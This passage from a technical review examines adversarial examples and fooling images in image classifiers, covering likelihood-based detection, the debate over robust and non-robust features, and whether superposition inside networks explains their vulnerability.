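The perceptual manifolds of a standard network can't all fill image space, either. A network can't assign more than 90% confidence to two classes at once, so the manifolds for the ten CIFAR-10 classes don't overlap. They therefore fill at most a tenth of image space each, on average, even though each has a participation ratio of about 3,060. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average is at most a thousandth. The actual volumes could be far smaller, and the participation ratio doesn't show whether they are. Salvatore and colleagues estimate a volume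 by treating the set as an ellipsoid, but this can overstate the volume, just as an ellipsoid fitted to the spots on the ruled lines would cover most of the paper.

The experiment does show that a small change to almost any image can make the least robust networks classify it with high confidence as a cat, and another small change can make them classify it with high confidence as a truck. Two random noise images of CIFAR-10 size have an average squared distance of 3,072/6 = 512. For these networks, the squared distance from a noise image to the confident image the search found was close to zero by comparison. The distances were slightly smaller when the search started from natural images of other classes.

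Nearness alone supports part of the conclusion about misalignment. If every noise image is close to one that the network confidently classifies as a cat, noise images that are far apart must be close to different "cats". There must then be an astronomical number of unrecognizable "cats", though they could still be a tiny share of the $256^{3072}$ possible images.

The comparison with natural images is also indirect, because those images are photographs from a dataset, while the images a person would confidently call a cat also include drawings, cats in odd colours and photographs with some static. Cat photographs can vary in more than ten ways even though their ratio is 10, because most of their variance lies in a few broad patterns of light and dark, which keep the ratio low however many finer differences there are.

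### The trend across 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks that differ in how well they resist small changes to photographs. They measured this resistance by robust accuracy, the share of test photographs that a network still labels correctly when an attack may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The participation ratio fell steadily as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust networks. In a few of these networks' classes, the ratio was roughly 80 to 140, and some samples were recognizable as a horse, a dog or a deer, although they had also started as noise.

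Inherited spread can't explain this trend, since every search started from the same kind of noise. The samples from robust networks lost most of that spread because the search had to move them much farther, up to a squared distance of about 600. So the participation ratio and the distance largely measure the same thing. Salvatore and colleagues say the link between them confirms a prediction of their theory, but samples that barely move will always keep the spread of the noise.

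The fixed 90% threshold also makes the networks harder to compare. Standard networks often assign at least 95% confidence to correctly labelled test photographs, but the robust ones assign only 60 to 70%. For a robust network, the search therefore had to find images that scored well above a typical real photograph, which may explain some of the extra distance.

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper that shares two of these authors, reports the opposite trend, with more accurate and more robust networks having high-confidence regions of *higher* dimension. It estimated the dimension of these regions by cutting through image space with random flat slices of different dimensions. The higher a region's dimension, the lower the dimension of a slice needed to meet it. The paper measured robustness to corrupted data rather than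 to deliberate attacks, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But the estimated dimension of a confident region evidently depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

### Likelihood as a warning signal

Nguyen and colleagues proposed discounting a classifier's confident labels when a generative model gives the image a low probability $p(X)$. They couldn't test this because generative models in 2014 didn't scale to datasets like ImageNet.

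Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the assumption that unfamiliar images get a low likelihood. Their main model was Glow, a network that converts images into simple random numbers by reversible steps, so it can calculate an exact probability density for each image. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and then gave it other kinds of images. The results are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

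| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |
| Uniform grey | 0.589 |

The model assigned much higher likelihoods to house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles it had trained on. The difference was 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 values, so a typical house number had a density roughly $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other types of generative model gave the same ranking, and averaging five Glow models didn't change it. A model trained on house numbers, however, assigned lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

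Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the higher likelihood of house-number images mostly to their lower contrast. These images have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so they sit near the middle of the distribution, where the density is high. The researchers confirmed that making images greyer raised their likelihood. Their mathematical analysis covers only a simplified version of Glow, but for that version it predicts that house numbers get the higher likelihood whatever the trained weights are.

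An image can have a high probability density without being typical. Suppose 3,072 numbers are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The list with the highest density is all zeros, and its density is about $e^{1536}$ times that of an ordinary draw. But no one will ever draw a list close to it, because nearly all the probability is spread over the enormous number of lists farther out. A uniform grey image is a little like the list of zeros.

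Glow rated static as extremely unlikely, so a likelihood threshold would probably reject it. The threshold may not reject the smooth, repetitive patterns that also fool classifiers, since simple images can be rated more likely than photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues didn't test fooling images, so these are only inferences from their results for grey images and noise.

One can instead reject images whose likelihood is too far above or below the normal value for the training data. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tested this check, which also fails on some images. After Glow was trained on photographs of celebrities, its likelihoods for CIFAR images were even closer to the normal value than those for new celebrity photographs, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting the celebrity photographs. Other generative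 models had less trouble with the same datasets. Someone who knew about the check could also search for images that have both a confident label and a normal likelihood, much as researchers did against OpenMax.

### Generative classifiers

A generative model can also do the classifying. A generative classifier estimates $p(x \mid c)$, the likelihood of image $x$ given class $c$, and applies Bayes' theorem:

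$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_k p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}.$$

*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) points out that a generative classifier's likelihoods can show that an image fits none of the classes because, unlike class probabilities, they don't have to add up to 1.

That advantage disappears if people look only at the class probabilities. Suppose real photographs of cats and dogs usually have a log-likelihood of about −7,000 under their own class, and a strange image has −9,000 under "cat" and −9,020 under "dog". Both values are far below normal, but if the classes are equally common, the gap of 20 makes "cat" more than 99.9999% probable. To detect the problem, the system has to check the likelihoods themselves, which Nalisnick and colleagues found unreliable for unfamiliar images.

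Recent generative classifiers do have other strengths. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used text-to-image models such as Imagen and Stable Diffusion as classifiers. The diffusion versions add noise to a picture, reconstruct it once for each possible label and choose the label whose reconstruction fits best. This is slow, but the classifiers came close to human accuracy on images unlike the usual training photographs. When an object's shape and texture conflicted, they nearly always classified it by shape. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) says diffusion classifiers reportedly resist misleading cues and adversarial examples. It also notes that competitive models on the leading robustness benchmark still rely on adversarial training.

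These tests mostly used images that have a correct label, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. They measure how often a classifier finds that label, not whether it would reject an image that has none. A classifier could do very well on them and still confidently label an unrecognizable pattern generated by a search for images that fool it.

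## Experiments with small changes to photographs: predictive patterns that people do not see

A search for confident errors can also start from a photograph that the classifier labels correctly. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples by slightly altering such photographs. AlexNet gave the label "ostrich" to every altered photograph they printed.

### The smallest change that alters a label

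For a picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces the label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m,$$

where $f$ gives the network's label and $m$ is the number of pixel values. The last condition keeps every value in the valid range. Solving this exactly is too hard for a deep network, so they used gradients to find an approximate solution.

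In "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013), Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example, a slightly altered copy that the network misclassified, for every picture they tried on every network they studied. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 photographs was 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

Random changes are far less harmful than changes chosen to cause errors. On MNIST, chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel made a small network mislabel every digit. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits almost unreadable to people, but about half still got the right label.

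The altered digits also fooled other networks to some extent. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half and trained a network on each half. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the digits altered to fool the first, compared with 2.4% of digits altered with random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per value, it misclassified 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. The two networks shared no training pictures, so the weakness can't come only from the particular pictures that one network saw.

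Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but scattered everywhere, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. This would explain why ordinary test pictures almost never include an adversarial example, but not why two networks would misclassify the same ones.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w^T x$. Adding a change $\eta$ to the picture gives

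$$w^T(x + \eta) = w^T x + w^T \eta.$$

If each value can change by at most $\epsilon$, the score rises most when values with positive weights increase by $\epsilon$ and values with negative weights decrease by $\epsilon$. With $n$ values and an average weight magnitude of $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of values even though each value still changes by only $\epsilon$.

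For example, if every weight has size 0.01 and each value changes by 0.03, about eight brightness steps, each change adds only 0.0003 to the score. The score moves by 0.9 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, and by 45 over the 150,528 values of a colour picture 224 pixels on a side. A move of 45 is far more than it takes for softmax to output a probability near 1. If the changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the score of the larger picture would typically move by only about 0.1.

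The example somewhat exaggerates the effect of picture size, because a network with more inputs would probably have smaller weights. If the weights for the larger picture were a seventh as large, its score would move by about 6.5, which is still a lot.

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. They tested the idea with a method that treats the network as exactly linear around each picture. It computes the gradient of the loss $J$ once and moves every pixel value by the same amount:

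$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J\bigr).$$

This "fast gradient sign method" made a deep network mislabel 89.4% of MNIST test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. The changes of 0.25 to pixel values were visible, but people could still read the digits easily. On CIFAR-10, another network mislabelled 87.15% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 96.6%. Such a crude method would fail if the networks' outputs curved sharply around each picture.

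Goodfellow and colleagues also found that the wrong label persisted over a wide range as they moved a picture further in the same direction, so the adversarial examples lay in broad regions. Broad regions make it easier for two networks to share an error, and the researchers suggested that networks trained on the same task also learn similar weights. When a deep network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that their explanation didn't account for all the shared errors.

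Adversarial training adds altered pictures with their correct labels to the training data. It reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

### What the linear account leaves unexplained

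A classifier with many inputs isn't necessarily fragile. Suppose a linear classifier distinguishes all-white pictures, with every value at +1, from all-black ones, with every value at −1. With 3,072 values and weights of 0.01, the scores are about +31 and −31. Changing every value by 0.03 moves the score by only 0.9, which doesn't change the label. Small changes are dangerous only if their combined effect on the score can exceed the normal gap between classes, and the linear account doesn't explain why training on photographs produces weights that allow this.

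Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, add that less linear classifiers aren't more resistant to adversarial examples, and that some of these examples work even where the linear approximation fails. They looked for the cause in the training data instead. They propose that photographs contain faint patterns that really do predict the label, and that networks learn them because training rewards anything predictive.

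### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. This is broader than a property that a particular network has learned to detect. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\bigr] > 0.$$

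It is a robust feature if the correlation stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Bigr] > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a positive correlation in ordinary pictures but a negative one after the attack.

Suppose every cat picture contained a faint pattern that added 0.005 to half of the pixel values and subtracted 0.005 from the rest, and every dog picture contained the reverse. People wouldn't notice, but a network could tell cats from dogs by adding up the pattern over thousands of values. An attacker could turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern by changing each value by 0.01, a much smaller change than it would take to turn a cat's ears into a dog's.

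### A dataset of robust features

To test whether real datasets contain both kinds of feature, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets. The first was meant to keep only the features that a robust classifier uses. For each training picture, they recorded the activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then took an unrelated picture and changed it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations. They gave this new picture the label of the original training picture. As a control, they built a second set in the same way, using an ordinary network.

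The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test pictures labelled correctly. The attacks limit the overall size (Euclidean length) of the change to each picture. A limit of 0.25 lets the picture's colour values change by about one brightness step on average.

| Training | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 | Attack up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
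| Ordinary, pictures built from the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary, pictures built from the ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on the pictures built from the robust network produced a network that correctly classified 48.20% of pictures under the weaker attack, compared with 4.49% for a network trained the same way on the original pictures. So the fragility depends on the training pictures as well as the training method. But the new network was much less robust than the one used to build its training set.

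### A dataset with labels that look wrong

The more surprising experiment used a training set in which nearly every label looks like a mistake. Ilyas and colleagues built it as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. For each training picture, choose a class at random.
3. Alter the picture slightly, until the network gives it the chosen label.
4. Store the altered picture with that label.

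A picture of a dog might therefore be labeled "cat" and still look exactly like a dog. The researchers then trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels. In a second version, they always used the next class on the list instead of choosing one at random, so all dogs were labeled "frog" and all cats were labeled "deer".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet accuracy (%) |
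|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, next class's label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. Because the labels were random, the visible animal or vehicle did not help predict them, so the new network had to learn from the alterations. It could then recognize real cats, so ordinary photographs of cats must contain something similar to the alterations labelled "cat".

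The second version is a harder test because a network that learned from the visible objects would label real dogs "frog" and get nearly everything wrong. The trained network reached 43.7% accuracy, which shows that the faint patterns could outweigh the visible objects when the two conflicted.

The figures for restricted ImageNet, a set of nine animal groups, look more impressive than they are because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in these groups are dogs. If all the classes were equally common, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. But this imbalance doesn't explain the results, because the altered training sets don't teach a network to favour "dog".

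Another possible problem is that the alterations contain weak traces of visible features, such as a hint of a cat's outline. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version. This objection is weaker for the version with the next class's label, because the much stronger visible features in those images would all lead the model to the wrong class.

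Ilyas and colleagues also suggest why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same faint patterns, a change to those patterns will fool both. They trained five network designs on the altered pictures labelled with the next class. Designs that learned more from these pictures were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original network. The theory predicts this relationship, though five designs is a small sample.

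### What a readable explanation may omit

If these patterns help a classifier label ordinary photographs, an explanation that people understand can be true but incomplete. Someone might explain a "cat" label by pointing to the ears and whiskers when a texture too faint to see contributed just as much to the logit. Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods designed to produce tidier explanations can hide such patterns, and that as long as a network relies on these patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

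The accuracies don't show how much an ordinary classifier relies on the patterns. A network trained only on altered pictures reached 63.3% on CIFAR-10, and the adversarially trained network, which should rely on the patterns much less, reached 90.83%. Many pictures evidently contain enough of both kinds of feature for a network to label them correctly using either one. An explanation based on visible features could therefore be nearly complete for one photograph and badly incomplete for another.

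The same issue arises in medical imaging. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. The new networks reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) of 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. In one example, a saliency map for an ordinary network's label on a kidney scan looked almost like noise and changed markedly after a tiny alteration to the scan. The map for an adversarially trained network stayed on the relevant anatomy.

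Adversarial training, which discourages a network from using the faint patterns, lowered balanced accuracy on the tissue slides from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when Mouton and colleagues degraded the images with blur, noise and similar effects, the adversarially trained network scored 45.78% and the ordinary one 24.89%. So the patterns are real evidence about tissue, but they are unreliable if a hospital's images differ from the training images. The study degraded the images artificially and used pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, which show much less detail than a doctor would normally work with.

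### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper suggests that adversarial examples are always features and never "bugs", meaning faults of one particular network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that both exist. He altered CIFAR-10 pictures to fool one network while keeping the correct label on ten others of the same design. The search minimized

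$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\bigl[L(f_i, x, y)\bigr],$$

where $f$ is the network to be fooled, the $f_i$ are the other ten and $L$ is the loss. The second term discourages any change that would also move the other networks away from the correct label $y$.

Ordinary adversarial examples fooled a newly trained network into giving the target label 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's examples did so only 0.8% of the time, although they fooled the original network almost as often as the ordinary ones did.

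He then repeated the mislabelled-dataset experiment, labelling each picture with the class after its true one. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples classified 23.7% of real pictures correctly, compared with 2.5% for a network trained on his. The second network had learned from the visible objects, and gave 75.9% of real pictures the next class's label. His adversarial examples therefore carried almost no useful signal about the target class.

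Even with ordinary adversarial examples, Nakkiran's network gave the next class's label more often (40.4%) than the correct one (23.7%). With a different limit on the changes, it gave the correct label slightly more often (33.2% against 27.3%). So whether the network follows the faint patterns more often than the visible objects depends on how the researchers construct the attack.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile without any faint pattern in the data. He trained a deep network to distinguish all-black from all-white pictures with a little pixel noise, and gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label. A linear classifier could resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value. But the deep network fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and changes of 0.01 then flipped its classification of almost every test picture. It had still been robust after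 one pass through the training data, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

He also criticized the definition of non-robust features. For any robust feature, one can invent another function that gives the same values on all real pictures but different values on pictures very close to them, so every dataset has non-robust features under the formal definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition doesn't quite capture the intuitive idea, but say that their experiments show something stronger, since an invented function of this kind wouldn't help a new network to label real pictures.

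Ilyas and his colleagues replied to Nakkiran that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their main point was that adversarial examples would remain even if the bugs were removed. They also noted that his examples didn't transfer to other networks and that a new network trained on them learned nothing, which fits their explanation of transfer. The reply is fair, but Nakkiran's result means that a flipped label on one altered photograph doesn't by itself show whether the alteration used a pattern found in real photographs or a fault in that one network.

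### Whether the patterns are useful for other kinds of learning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the patterns are useful only for learning from labels. They used datasets of robust and non-robust features built by matching activations, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They trained networks on these pictures without labels, using methods such as contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to different altered versions of the same picture, and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on the resulting representations.

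The table shows results for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Each number is a method's accuracy divided by its accuracy with the original photographs.

| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and not truly useful features. The results are better evidence that the features are tied to one way of learning than that they are not useful. In a picture from the non-robust dataset, the visible content is unrelated to the label, and training without labels gives a network little pressure to represent a faint pattern instead of that content. The network could fail to learn the pattern even if the pattern were an excellent clue to the class.

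They also found that adversarial examples made for a network trained by one method hardly ever fooled networks trained by another. This result is harder to explain away, because if all the networks had picked up the same faint patterns from photographs, the examples should have fooled other networks more often.

Li and colleagues also doubted the robust dataset, because networks trained on it had little resistance to stronger attacks. They took this to suggest that robust features alone may not make a network robust.

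### The dispute in 2026

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the main experiments from both sides of the debate over features and bugs. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples reached 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the training labels were random and 33.4% when each label was the next class. Networks trained on examples built by Nakkiran's method reached 11.3% and 7.8%, roughly what guessing would give. Both original findings therefore hold up, and Crawford and colleagues place features and bugs at opposite ends of a continuous scale.

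To place an adversarial example on this scale, the researchers trained four more networks of the same design, starting from different random weights. They measured how much the alteration changed the four networks' average output, compared with the usual difference in output between real pictures of the two classes. A score near 0 means the alteration had little effect on networks other than the one attacked, and a score of 1 means it affected them as much as a real change of class would.

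The mixture depended on the size of the attack. When each value could change by one brightness step, 64.3% of the successful adversarial examples scored below 0.10. The share fell to 39.6% with a limit of three steps and to 0.2% with a limit of eight. Very small attacks therefore mostly exploited faults in one network, while larger ones mostly used patterns that the networks shared. The low-scoring examples were also easy to undo. When the researchers slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured examples built by Nakkiran's method, about 86% regained their correct label, while about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one.

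The measure is reliable only if everything the networks share comes from the data. Since all five have the same design and training procedure, they could also share a fault unrelated to photographs, and the measure would count it as a feature.

Crawford and colleagues explain the weakness of Ilyas and colleagues' robust dataset differently. They found that its pictures still contain non-robust features, which ordinary training picks up again. With changes limited to eight brightness steps, a network trained on such pictures classified only 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. If they are right, the dataset doesn't cleanly separate robust from non-robust features, but this isn't evidence against robust features themselves.

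There is now strong evidence that networks can learn useful patterns invisible to people, at least for the small and medium-sized classifiers in these studies. It's less clear how much ordinary classifiers depend on these patterns and why networks become sensitive to them. Interference between overlapping features inside the network is one possible cause of this sensitivity.

Such patterns may also mislead a classifier on photographs that no one has altered. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In their main comparisons, the adversarially trained network was right and the ordinary network wrong on 4.3% to 5.0% of the photographs. For one pair of networks, removing fine detail from these photographs let the ordinary network label 31.8% of them correctly. They conclude that the fine detail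 had been pushing the network away from the correct label for the visible object.

That may be true of some of the photographs, but the ordinary network had already mislabelled all of them, so any change could only raise its accuracy. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from this group and added a similar number of others. Photographs close to the boundary between two labels would behave in much the same way, whatever had caused the original mistake.

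## Experiments that test whether superposition causes misclassification

Small changes to a photograph could have large effects because features overlap inside the network and interfere with one another. This interference stays low on ordinary pictures because few features are active at once and their contributions partly cancel. An attacker can choose changes whose contributions add up instead. If this is why classifiers mislabel adversarial examples, then the overlap that makes networks hard to interpret also causes these errors.

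### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a layer stores 102 features in 51 dimensions, along directions of length 1. The largest overlap between two directions, ignoring its sign, must be at least 1/√101, or about 0.0995. One arrangement achieves this minimum, with every pair overlapping by plus or minus 1/√101.

Let "wheels" be one of these features, and let the picture contain no wheels. An attacker changes each of the other 101 features by 0.1, upwards if its overlap with "wheels" is positive and downwards if it is negative. The readout for wheels rises by

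$$101 \times 0.1 \times 0.0995 \approx 1.0,$$

which is what a picture with wheels at strength 1 would produce. With random signs, the readout would typically move by only 0.1.

A negative bias can block ordinary interference but not this attack. Three other features at strength 1 can raise the readout by at most 0.3, so a bias of −0.3 would cancel their effect. The attack raises the readout by 1.0, so 0.7 would remain after the same bias.

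How much the attacker gains from the overlap depends on how the changes to the features are limited. If no feature may change by more than 0.1, changing "wheels" alone moves its readout by 0.1, and changing all 102 features moves it by 1.1, eleven times as much. The gain is far smaller if the limit is on the total squared change. The squares of the 101 changes of 0.1 to the other features add up to about 1, and with that same total, changing "wheels" alone would move its readout by 1.0. The best attack changes "wheels" by 0.71 and each of the others by 0.07, which moves the readout by 1.41, so the overlap multiplies the effect by only √2. For $d$ directions spread evenly over $m$ dimensions in this way, the factor is $\sqrt{d/m}$, so a layer would need four times as many features per dimension to double the factor.

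Changing "wheels" directly hardly counts as an attack, though, because the picture would then contain wheels. Interference produces the "wheels" readout in a picture that has none. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can set each feature separately, but a real attacker changes pixels, and the earlier layers determine which combinations of features a small pixel change can produce.

### Toy networks with known features

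Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in the toy networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. As superposition formed, the networks' vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled, and this vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this work with networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units. To control superposition, they varied the sparsity of the data across 30 networks, with each feature present between 10% and 100% of the time. The networks stored more features as the features became rarer. The attack added a little noise to an input and then took one step along the gradient, for a total change of 10% of the average input's length. They measured vulnerability as how much the attack damaged the reconstruction, relative to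 the damage in a network without superposition.

Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except for a dip where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. The number of features per dimension therefore isn't enough to predict how vulnerable a network is. The linear calculation doesn't predict the dip, because 51 opposite pairs in 51 dimensions give the attacker the same factor of √2 as the evenly spread arrangement. The dip may occur because the ReLU in the readout removes negative interference.

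Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs under attack, so the networks are harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because with fewer active features the gradient passes through fewer active ReLUs. They also tested the relationship in the other direction, which avoids the problem, by using adversarial training without changing the data. They gave clean and attacked inputs equal weight. At a given sparsity, the resulting networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

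But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others. Alternatively, adversarial training may make a network robust in some other way and lower superposition as a side effect.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by leaving the network fewer features to store. The experiment used the same toy setup, but with 30 strong features, whose values went up to 6, and 70 weak ones, whose values went up to 0.2. The weak features stood in for non-robust features, the faint predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels, while an ordinary network dropped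 none at two of these levels. The adversarially trained network also had less superposition.

The size of the attack makes the exact match less impressive. With these settings, an attack of 10% of the average input's length has a size of roughly 1, several times the largest value a weak feature can take. The attack could erase or fake any weak feature, so storing them would have helped the network little. The features also had no connection to a label, though such a connection is central to the original definition of non-robust features. Still, the experiment shows how adversarial training can lower superposition by changing which features a network keeps.

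### Adversarial training in ResNet-18

Nobody knows the full set of features in a real image classifier or can directly set its amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis could therefore test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with versions adversarially trained against attacks of three sizes, all on ImageNet.

They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. They reasoned that a layer with more superposition has more features, and more of them active in each picture, so the autoencoder should make larger errors. When the number of directions per input was fixed at 8, 16 or 32, the errors were consistently smaller for the more robust networks.

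Gorton and Lewis write that the only alternative would be some other change that lowers the error, and that they have no hypothesis for what it could be. The activations of robust networks may simply be less varied. Suppose one layer uses 8 features in every picture and another uses 16, with the features in each layer at right angles to each other. An autoencoder limited to 8 directions can describe everything in the 8-feature layer but must leave out half the features in the 16-feature layer. Its error would be much lower for the 8-feature layer, although neither layer has superposition.

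There is some evidence that this happens, at least in a language model. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) gave the language model GPT-2 Small either ordinary or adversarial further training. Adversarial training lowered the autoencoder's error by 2.65%. It also concentrated the activations' variance in fewer directions, which he measured without an autoencoder. Such activations are easier to compress however much their features overlap. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activations to a standard mean and spread, but this doesn't remove differences in how the neurons vary together.

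Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder directions were active for clean and attacked images. They expected more for attacked images if attacks work by activating many interfering features. In the last stage of ResNet-18, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under a strong attack with many gradient steps, but only to 128 under a one-step attack. Interference may not explain even the large rise, because an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may need more directions to describe any unusual activations.

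### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they measured how evenly a layer's activation is spread over the autoencoder's directions. If $p_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the total, the effective number of features is

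$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}.$$

If four directions each have a quarter of the total, $F = 4$. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Bereska and colleagues treat a layer as having superposition when $F$ is larger than the number of neurons in the layer.

The effect of adversarial training depended on the task and the size of the network. The effective number of features as much as doubled when networks had to distinguish only two classes, but fell by up to 60% when there were ten. Narrow networks tended to lose features and wide ones to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. When the network was a quarter of its normal width, the deep layers gained none.

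These results don't necessarily contradict those of Gorton and Lewis. Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes, which is much harder than CIFAR-10. Bereska and colleagues would expect a hard task to reduce the number of features. But these results still count against the simple prediction that networks become robust by reducing superposition, because some networks became more robust while their effective number of features grew.

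Neither measure accounts for the angles between features, which determine the interference. $F$ can rise because a network uses the same features more evenly. It also depends on how the autoencoder was trained, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using it to compare networks rather than as a literal count.

### The best attack on a crowded layer

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) avoided autoencoders by studying the class directions, which they could read from the output layer's weights. In their synthetic task, each input contained some numbers as evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct label was the class whose numbers had the largest sum. The researchers could recompute the correct label after an attack, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but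 not the correct label.

The network first compressed the input $x$ into $m$ dimensions, $h = W_e x$, and then computed the logit of each class as $z_c = w_c^T h$. Suppose an attacker wants to move an input from class $s$ to class $t$. A change $\delta$ to the input changes the gap between the two logits, $z_t - z_s$, by

$$(w_t - w_s)^T W_e\,\delta = g^T\delta, \qquad g = W_e^T (w_t - w_s).$$

For a change of fixed length $\epsilon$, this product is largest when $\delta$ points the same way as $g$, so the best attack is

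$$\delta^\star = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

The change to each input number is proportional to the dot product of $v_i$, that number's direction in the compressed layer, and $w_t - w_s$. After training, each $v_i$ lay close to the direction of the class that its input number was evidence for.

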